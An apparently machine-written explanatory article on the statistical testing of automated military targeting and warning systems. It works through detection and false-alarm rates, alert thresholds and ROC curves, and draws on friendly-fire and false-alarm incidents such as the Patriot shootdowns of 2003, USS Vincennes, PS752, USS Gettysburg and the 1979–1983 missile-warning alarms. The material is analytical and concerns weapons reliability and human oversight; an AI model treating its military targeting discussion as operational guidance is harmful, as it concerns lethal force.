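# Statistical verification of automated targeting and warning systems before autonomous use

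## What is being tested and what can go wrong

An automated targeting or warning system uses sensors and software to look for threats or military targets and report what it finds. Missile-warning networks and air defence batteries have worked this way for decades. Newer systems use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from labelled examples, to find vehicles or buildings in drone video and satellite images. Before a military lets such a system inform or carry out a strike, somebody has to decide how often it may be wrong and whether tests show that it stays within that limit. In statistical verification, testers run the system on cases whose right answers they know, count the errors, and infer from the counts how often the system will err in use.

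### From sensor to strike

The chain begins with a sensor, such as a radar or an infrared camera. Software picks detections out of the raw signal and links successive detections of what appears to be one object into a track, a record of where the object is and how it moves. A classifier then assigns the track to a category (missile launcher, truck, airliner), usually with a score for how well the data fit. The system may also recommend an action based on the classification. Finally, a person or software decides whether to engage, that is, to fire a weapon.

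US planners divide the same chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The latest public edition of the joint targeting doctrine (U.S. Department of Defense, 2018) places identification in the fix step and the decision to engage in the target step. Before that decision, staff check that the target fits the commander's guidance, that no restriction protects it, and that a strike would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Identification continues until the weapon strikes, in case something changes. An object that nobody can yet identify stays "unknown" while the search continues. If the sensors lose the track, the fix step probably has to start again.

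Detection, tracking and classification can each fail separately. A tracker may swap two trucks that pass each other under a bridge, so that a correct label, "launcher", ends up on the wrong vehicle. If each stage is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Testing only the classifier, on neatly cropped pictures, does not measure this combined rate.

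### Four roles for the machine

How much an error matters depends on how far down the chain the machine runs before a person steps in.

When a machine only warns a person, somebody still has to find out what the object is. A false alarm takes up people's attention and time, though in missile warning it can do much more harm if leaders believe it.

A machine that *recommends a target* has already identified it and may also have ranked the candidates. A person then decides whether to strike, often with little information beyond what the machine displays. This category includes decision-support tools and many weapons that are semi-autonomous under *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs US work in this area. The directive allows the software in these weapons to find, cue and prioritise targets, provided that an operator selects the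 individual target or specific group.

When a machine *fires unless a person objects*, the operator watches and can halt an engagement, but the weapon fires if he does nothing. A machine that *fires alone* selects and engages targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the popular names for these arrangements: human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for full autonomy. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a supervised weapon as autonomous too, since it can fire without further input. One weapon can have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, so its role may depend on a setting.

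The boundaries are less clear in the field. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, the US definitions leave it unclear whether a person has still selected the targets. A similar problem arose on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Investigators cited in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) concluded that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that its software had then selected the specific object to hit, probably propane tanks.

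In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the text and reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that it describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions", while a new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but it also warns against over-reliance on AI output. It is more a forecast than an order, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Still, the AI company Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon uses, fell out with the department partly over whether the technology is reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

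The rules on testing are also changing. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the autonomy directive. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the department would limit the risks if the new version compressed testing. A draft UN agreement would have required autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, but US and Russian diplomats removed that requirement in September, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*.

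### Four outcomes and what to compute from them

A system that sorts objects into targets and non-targets has four possible outcomes for each object. In a hypothetical test, it examines 2,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers and 1,900 are ordinary trucks.

| | Launcher (100) | Ordinary truck (1,900) |
|---|---|---|
| **System raises an alert** | 95 correct detections | 95 false alarms |
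| **System raises no alert** | 5 misses | 1,805 correct rejections |

Four measures follow from the table.

- The detection rate is the share of real launchers that the system reports: 95 / 100 = 95%. Machine-learning engineers call it recall.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless vehicles that it wrongly flags: 95 / 1,900 = 5%.
- The base rate is the share of launchers among all the vehicles: 100 / 2,000 = 5%. It describes the place and the moment, and would be the same if nobody had switched the system on.
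- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: 95 / (95 + 95) = 50%.

People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false. Here the system wrongly flags 95 of 1,900 trucks, a false-alarm rate of 5%, but those 95 false alarms make up half of its 190 alerts. If launchers were rarer, precision would be even lower.

The consequences of the 95 false alarms depend on the system's role. If it only issues warnings, somebody looks at a truck each time and moves on, whereas a system that fires on its own would carry out 95 attacks on trucks.

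### The alert threshold

The counts in the table depend on a choice that somebody made before the test. The classifier gives each vehicle a score, say from 0 to 1, and the system raises an alert when the score exceeds the alert threshold. Suppose the threshold stood at 0.7. With the same software and the same 2,000 vehicles, other thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Launchers detected | Launchers missed | False alarms | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
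|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 19 | 70% | 1% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 99 | 1 | 380 | 99% | 20% | 21% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 25 more launchers and adds 76 false alarms, about three for each extra launcher. Lowering it further to 0.4 catches only four more and adds 285 false alarms, about 71 for each. Catching the last few launchers adds so many false alarms because those launchers look most like trucks.

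Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that comes from radar, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. A threshold so high that nothing exceeds it gives the bottom left corner, with no false alarms and no detections, and one so low that everything exceeds it gives the top right. Random guessing would give the straight diagonal between these corners, and a good system's curve bulges away from it towards the top left. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. To get a better curve, the developers need a better sensor, a better classifier or more information about each object.

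The curve does not include the base rate, because each axis uses only one column of the outcome table, so the same curve can correspond to very different precision in different places. It also does not determine which point to choose, since that depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The U.S. Department of Defense directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and not as never engaging at all. This definition excludes only the bottom left corner of the curve, where the system never engages.

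### What "95% accurate" leaves out

Accuracy, in the usual technical sense, is the share of all answers that are right. When most objects are harmless, it mostly measures how often the system is right about the harmless ones. In the first table, accuracy is (95 + 1,805) / 2,000, or 95%. A system that never raises an alert would have the same accuracy, because it would be right about all 1,900 trucks and wrong about all 100 launchers. Moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy to 97.6%, but it also increases the number of missed launchers from 5 to 30.

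The claim must also state its unit, such as a frame or a truck. Suppose a camera watches one harmless truck for 60 video frames, and the software wrongly flags 5% of frames. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on that truck is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the software instead flags the same 5% of harmless trucks in every frame and never flags the others, the chance for a randomly chosen harmless truck is 5%. A supplier could report "5% false alarms" in both cases, but the crew would have to deal with false alarms on about 19 times as many trucks in the first case.

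A system's accuracy can also vary with operating conditions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the U.S. Department of Defense's manual for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, defines accuracy as the percentage of correct answers "over a specific dataset". Suppose that 1,600 of the 2,000 test vehicles stood in open desert, where the system made 20 errors, and 400 stood in towns, where it made 80. Overall accuracy is still 95%, but it is almost 99% in the desert and 80% in towns, and the 80% is what matters to a unit about to fight in a town. Testers can split results this way only for conditions they thought to record, and according to the manual, AI models commonly depend on operating conditions in ways that are "difficult-to-anticipate".

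### Built to specification, and fit for use

Engineers separate two questions that a test can answer. Verification asks whether the developers built the system to its specification. Validation asks whether the system is fit for the use that people will make of it. (The phrase "statistical verification" usually covers both.)

A system that meets its specification may still fail in the field. Suppose a contract requires the software to detect 95% of a certain launcher from five kilometres in daylight, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on a given set of trucks. The developers deliver this, and verification succeeds. If the enemy then drapes nets over the launchers and moves them at night, the software still meets its specification but is close to useless. Conversely, a system that falls short at five kilometres may work well for crews who never use it beyond two.

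The U.S. Department of Defense includes both in its definition of failure as an inability to perform "as intended or designed". It lists causes such as coding errors, malfunctions, decoys, jamming, faulty interaction between operator and machine, and unanticipated battlefield situations. Decoys and unanticipated situations can defeat a system that fully meets its specification. "Validation" also has a different meaning in machine learning, where a "validation dataset" is data that developers use to tune a model while they are still building it. The department's testing manual follows that usage. A good score on such a dataset is no evidence of validation in the engineering sense.

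### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

Two systems can have the same false-alarm rate of 5% and still differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose one has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm each time it looks at any truck, regardless of what happened on the previous look. The other mistakes every water tanker for a launcher but is right about all other trucks. In a test with 1,900 trucks, 95 of them tankers, both systems produce about 95 false alarms.

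If the system must flag a truck on two separate looks before it raises an alert, the false-alarm rate from random errors falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is about five trucks in 1,900. The rule also makes the system miss more real targets. Repeated looks do not remove the tanker error. On a supply route where 40% of the trucks are tankers, the false-alarm rate becomes 40%, even though the software has not changed. An enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it. Every copy of the software has the same fault, so a hundred drones that fly over the same tanker will all make the same mistake, and their agreement may look like confirmation.

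Real systems make both kinds of error, and machine-learning systems can have repeating errors that their developers don't know about, because nobody wrote the rule that produces them. Retraining may change where these errors occur. The U.S. Department of Defense manual warns testers that several training runs on the same data can yield different models, so a new version may handle tankers correctly and fail on buses.

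Testers should therefore not count repeated passes over the same vehicle as independent tests. A thousand passes over one tanker may produce many false alarms, but they reveal only one fault. Testers also can't learn how the system handles tankers by testing it on other trucks, however many passes they make.

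## What air defence and missile warning failures show

Several of the worst errors in air defence and missile warning led to official inquiries, and few newer targeting systems are nearly as well documented. For each case, it helps to separate the sensor data, how the software processed the data and what people did next, then ask whether a test could have found the fault beforehand.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

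Patriot is a US Army surface-to-air missile system. A battery, or fire unit, has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

Patriot performed well against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it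 for an enemy one.

The board put much weight on exposure, meaning how often the system had a chance to make the mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, with some 60 fire units deployed beneath them. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could bring an aircraft down. There were nine missile attacks, which coalition sorties outnumbered by more than 4,000 to 1.

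Friendly aircraft were shot down in only two of 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, but they were the targets in two of the 11 engagements, or 18%. The rates differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

### Why the Tornado looked like a missile

Late on 22 March 2003 two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence published the British inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

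The radar had tracked a real aircraft, but Patriot's software misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile. The software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. Such broad criteria have the same effect as a low alert threshold. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

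One of the criteria was the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a radio interrogator sends a coded signal and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

The Tornado's transponder was probably broken. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before engine start and found it working. A British air defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a type of power supply failure that might not show in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but a crew could follow them only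 if it knew the equipment had failed.

The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, although its Mode 4 interrogator worked. If a power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole transponder, the Mode 1 codes might not have helped, but the inquiry judged that their absence made the accident more likely.

The battery also had limited information from outside sources. Its communications suite had not yet arrived from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry concluded that the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with faulty IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

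The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, received no IFF reply and had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on those specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed, but waiting would have been a poor choice against a real missile.

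According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news story, U.S. Central Command found no negligence and blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder. The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The British account is more useful to testers. Some transponders will fail in 41,000 sorties, so a system that can fire on an aircraft because one transponder is silent needs to be tested with the transponder switched off.

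### How an order to get ready became an order to fire

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the sequence of events in the second shootdown, on 2 April, which began with a false detection. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's later efforts to improve operators' vigilance.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before any shot, so fire units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. This meant nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

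A Patriot unit reported an incoming ballistic missile, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired a PAC-3 missile, whose onboard seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found an F/A-18.

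The safeguard thus contributed to the accident. Standby status let people check a second time, but it also turned a routine instruction to prepare into a command to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

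Hawley traces the deeper fault to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. Its control logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic-missile system designed for nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost anything incoming would be a warhead. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. Early studies he contributed to found its algorithms too "brittle" for conventional air threats, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement.

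### What the Army already knew

Earlier tests had found much of this. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and that it remained "puzzled" why nobody had pushed through a robust fix. According to Hawley, there were anecdotal reports of close calls in automatic mode in 1991, and some of the same kinds of incident occurred in later operational tests. A technical specialist on the 2003 investigation told Hawley that his 1992 working paper on the human side of automated air defence had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

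Meanwhile the Army had cut the training of Patriot operators and put less experienced crews at the consoles. The general in charge of air defence training later described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Not every fault was on record beforehand. The public accounts include no prewar test of the anti-radiation criteria against friendly aircraft flying their actual return routes. Such a test, with IFF off and the wartime software loaded, would have cost little by the standards of missile testing and could well have exposed the problem.

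After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval. Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came. The Army later added oversight to the engagement process and built incidents like those of 2003 into training. Hawley nevertheless reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not go as planned.

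Hawley argues that crews who insist on controlling every engagement could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack, and he does not oppose automation as such. He objects to calling a system supervised just because a person sits at the console. He writes that such a system is in effect fully automatic in the hands of a badly trained crew.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Patriot crews believed a wrong classification. On the cruiser USS Vincennes the recorded data were largely right and the crew misread them.

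On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking with weapons control. A US Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later examined the system's recordings. They show an aircraft climbing steadily within a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter that was descending and gaining speed. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the captain fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

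The F-14 label seems to have arisen because an operator selected the airliner's track but probably left the interrogation zone over the airport, where the interrogator could pick up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. After someone called out "F-14", others in the dark, noisy control room interpreted later readings to fit that label. Fogarty's inquiry blamed stress and the unconscious distortion of data for much of the error. The large screens did not display altitude, so an operator had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The inquiry recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" directly.

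The radar and the tracking software would each have passed a test. To find this fault, testers would have needed to observe a full crew busy with a surface battle while an ordinary airliner took off behind it.

### Ukraine International flight 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at US forces in Iraq and put its air defences on alert for retaliation. That morning, a short-range air defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukraine International Airlines Boeing 737, killing all 176 people on board.

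According to Iran's accident investigators, soldiers had moved the launcher vehicle without realigning its system with north, so every bearing it reported was wrong by more than 100 degrees. An error like this rotates the whole picture around the launcher but doesn't change distance, speed or height, so the display could have looked normal. An airliner that had just left the capital's main airport appeared to be a target approaching from the south-west. The operator tried to report it to a coordination centre, got no reply and fired without the permission that procedure required. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, set up a forensic team to examine the case. The team found no evidence of premeditation, but it considered the Iranian account incomplete and held senior authorities responsible for the conditions that made the error possible.

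No factory test could have caught the misalignment, because it arose when the unit moved. The crew could have caught it in the field by comparing the measured bearing of a known object, such as a scheduled airliner, with its true bearing after each move. An error of 100 degrees would have been obvious immediately. Test results for such a system apply only to units that are set up correctly, so crews need to check the set-up every time.

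### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18F jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

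Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the group with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the returning jets for more of these weapons. Several sources of information had failed or were degraded. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts from the same investigation that the ship had reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems. IFF had failed intermittently for weeks, sometimes showing stale data and sometimes failing to match replies with tracks. Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft share positions, had dropped out for about three hours that evening. The two jets under fire were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

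The people on duty did not know how unreliable the display was. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the shift had changed while the jets were returning, and that the incoming operators had not heard about the IFF fault. Observers on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

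The investigation found that the captain's decision was wrong on the information available to him, despite the equipment problems, and the Navy relieved him the following month. The Navy's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), cites too little integrated training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It omits the IFF fault, so a tester who relied on it would miss the equipment's role in the incident.

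The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and one official complained that their joint exercise had left no time to retry anything that did not work. A Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Nineteen years before the incident, the Defense Science Board had warned about weak IFF and about assuming that air defence systems, including Aegis, share data reliably. An exercise with IFF degraded and the data link down, run by a watch team that had not been told about either fault, would have closely resembled the conditions that night.

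### A comparison from crewed fighters

People with far less automation make the same mistake. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggested ground-based missiles. But Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later cited unnamed sources who said that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were reportedly entering Kuwaiti airspace.

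Kuwait accepted responsibility and both countries opened investigations, according to the Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior*. Neither country appears to have published final findings by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, in a version from September or later, still listed the three aircraft only as destroyed by friendly fire. If the reports about the fighter are right, the case should not be counted as a failure of automated ground-based air defences, although the first announcement could easily have led to that classification.

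A US F-16 lost near Iran on 4 December 2026 may be a second example. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that another American fighter is believed to have shot it down, although other accounts published the same day did not rule out enemy fire or mechanical failure.

Such cases matter for judging automation because crews without an automated system also make errors. A fair comparison needs their error rate under the same conditions, which nobody has published either.

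The comparison should also include misses. On 1 March 2026, the day before the F-15Es went down, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Army investigators concluded that the drone had evaded the defences, according to a US official cited in the Associated Press' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. Within about a day, forces in Kuwait had failed to stop a real attacker and had shot down three friendly F-15Es. A rule that made everyone slower to fire might have saved the aircraft, but it would not have saved the soldiers and could have let more drones through.

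### False attacks on missile-warning screens

Missile-warning networks do not fire anything. Their false alarms are dangerous because leaders might launch nuclear weapons before the supposed attack arrives.

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack, showed a massive Soviet strike. Screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed the same. Data from a simulated attack, meant for testing, had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no launches, and ended the alarm within minutes. By then, fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD later built a separate facility so that tests would not run on the operational system.

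The false alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 began in the messages that NORAD's computers sent to other command centres. The computers constantly sent test messages to prove that the lines worked. These had the same form as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip, worth less than a dollar, began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two incoming missiles, then many more, and the count kept changing erratically. Bomber crews started their engines. Neither NORAD's own screens nor the sensors showed an attack. The second alarm came while technicians were running the same equipment to find the fault. The messages lacked an adequate check for corruption in transit, although such checks were already standard in commercial computing. A short test that altered a few digits and checked whether the receiving end rejected the message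 would have found the weakness.

In the Soviet case, the false alarm began at the sensor. On 26 September 1983 a new satellite network reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's hot exhaust would stand out against dark space. That night the satellite, the sun and high clouds lined up so that reflected sunlight reached the detector, and the software rated the launch reports as highly reliable. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He explained that he did not expect a real first strike to consist of only five missiles, that he did not trust the new system and that ground radars had not confirmed anything. Much of the public account of his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. The error depended on the season, the hour and the clouds, so months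 of successful trials at other times could have missed it.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the American network's false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1980, also reported how often lesser alerts occurred. From January 1979 to June 1980, warning officers held 3,703 routine conferences to assess what the sensors had picked up, nearly seven a day. Many of these concerned real events, such as Soviet test launches. Another 147 conferences dealt with a possible threat, roughly one every four days, and four went on to the next level of seriousness. Every indication of an attack was false, since the Soviet Union never attacked. The routine alerts gave the staff constant practice at dismissing alarms, which presumably helped in 1979 but could have been dangerous if a real attack had come.

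### Why a second, independent sensor helps

In all three missile-warning cases, people had other information to compare with the alarm. US practice requires confirmation from both satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars, which detect the missile in flight. Because these sensors work by different physics, sunlight on a cloud may cause a false satellite detection but will not produce a radar track.

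The benefit is easy to estimate. Suppose that satellites and radars each produce 50 false attack reports a year, at random times, and that each report stands for 10 minutes before somebody dismisses it. A satellite report overlaps with a radar report if the two start within 10 minutes of each other, in either order. The expected number of overlaps per year is

2 × 50 × 50 × (10 / 525,600) ≈ 0.095,

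where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. One hundred single-sensor false alarms a year become one double false alarm in about ten years.

This holds only if the errors stay independent until they reach the person who decides. In 1979 the false attack appeared on screens in several command centres at once, but their agreement added no evidence because they all drew on the same contaminated computer system. Officers had to check the sensors directly. Agreement between a battery and its headquarters likewise adds no evidence when both are looking at the same track.

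Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack means missing more real ones. If each sensor detects 95% of real attacks and misses independently, both will detect only about 90% of them. Waiting for the second sensor also takes time. A nuclear warning centre may have minutes, but a battery under attack may have no time at all. A less demanding cross-check, through a working data link to someone who knew which aircraft were due back, might still have saved the Tornado's crew.

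### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

Investigations of this kind are a good source of failure modes that a test planner can reproduce in trials, such as a silent transponder, interference that creates a false track, a launcher that nobody has realigned, or test data on a live display. These trials can show that a system has a known problem, but a system that passes them all may still fail in a way that has not been seen before.

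Estimating an error rate requires a count of errors and a count of opportunities for error, and military records seldom include both. The Patriot figures are unusually complete, but even they support only a rough estimate. If Patriot units had several million sightings of friendly aircraft, the rate per sighting was below one in a million, far lower than the rate per sortie. The two shootdowns also happened under different conditions, because commanders changed the operating procedure between them. Even under constant conditions, two shootdowns would be too few for a precise estimate, since the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 0.2 to 7 shootdowns per campaign of that size.

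Near misses would add far more data, because they happen more often than shootdowns. Hawley's anecdotal reports are the only source on Patriot's near misses in 1991. IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who described near friendly-fire incidents as common in the current Strait of Hormuz operations. The official gave no number, so nobody outside the military can tell whether the F-16 shootdown was the first error in thousands of encounters or the one error in ten that destroyed an aircraft.

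## What civil aviation's warning systems show

Civil aviation comes much closer than any military force to counting both errors and opportunities for error. Airliners have carried automatic warnings about terrain since the 1970s and about other aircraft since the early 1990s. Regulators and manufacturers record alerts on ordinary flights as well as on those that crash.

Unwanted alerts can be false alarms or nuisance alerts. A terrain warning is a false alarm if a faulty sensor triggers it when there is no high ground nearby. Engineers call it a nuisance alert if the system correctly detects a hill that the pilots can already see and are about to turn away from. In that case the system followed its rules, but the crew did not need the warning. Published figures often mix the two.

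### Ground-proximity warning

In many of the worst airliner crashes, the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground without realising how close the ground was. US regulators first required large airlines to install a ground proximity warning system (GPWS) in 1974, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

The first version used a radio altimeter, which measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground below. A computer combined this height with the descent rate, airspeed, landing gear and flap positions, and the signal from the runway's glideslope, a radio beam that marks the correct descent path. If the ground seemed to be approaching too fast, the system played a voice warning to pull up.

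The system had no map and measured nothing ahead of the aircraft. When an airliner on a safe approach crossed a ridge, its radio height could shrink as fast as in a dangerous descent and set off a false warning. The same limitation caused late and missed warnings. When an aircraft flew towards a cliff, its radio height started to shrink only when it was almost too late to avoid a crash. With its gear and flaps set for landing, an aircraft sinking towards a hillside short of the runway produced readings much like those of one about to touch down. When an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, the warning began about 12 seconds before impact, and only four of those aboard survived.

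The enhanced version (EGPWS), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in 1997, compares the aircraft's position and the flight path ahead with a stored terrain database. It also sets a minimum safe height around each airport that applies regardless of gear and flap position. This information let designers make warnings earlier and remove many unwanted alerts, which amounts to a better ROC curve.

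A US government research centre estimated the gain by modelling 44 crashes of small turbine aircraft that had no such equipment. It concluded that the old system could have prevented 33 of them and the enhanced one 42. The centre then studied nine airline crashes in detail and found that the basic equipment already on board should have prevented four. In two of these, the equipment had malfunctioned or been disconnected. In the other two, the warning sounded but the crews did not act decisively. Models of what a warning could prevent can easily omit both problems.

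### What happened after the terrain database arrived

AIN (2008), an aviation news outlet, reported that aircraft with the enhanced system had made more than 60 million flights over seven years without a single crash of this kind. That is strong evidence, although zero crashes in 60 million flights is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about one in 20 million. It also doesn't prove that the equipment was the only cause, since airlines that bought it early may have been safer in other ways. Don Bateman, the Honeywell engineer most responsible for the system, credited compulsory terrain warning with only part of the improvement in North America and western Europe, according to FlightGlobal's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall*. Bateman (2015) later wrote that the risk of losing a Western-built jet had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 in 20 years, but that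 figure includes other kinds of accident.

The perfect record ended in May 2012, when a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit Mount Salak, killing all 45 people aboard. The terrain warning had sounded 38 seconds before impact. Investigators found that the captain had switched it off, apparently because he thought the database was wrong.

Terrain alerts are rare. FlightGlobal reported that the UK Civil Aviation Authority found British crews could expect about 26 per million flights, with false alarms seven times as common as genuine warnings. If that ratio holds for all 26, about 23 are false and three are genuine, a precision of one in eight. A pilot who makes 12,000 flights in a career would have about a 30% chance of hearing any alert. Honeywell's analysis of 500,000 flights in 2005 suggested a higher rate, as many as 60 warnings per million departures. At that rate,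 its sample would have contained only about 30 warnings, so the estimate could be well off by chance alone.

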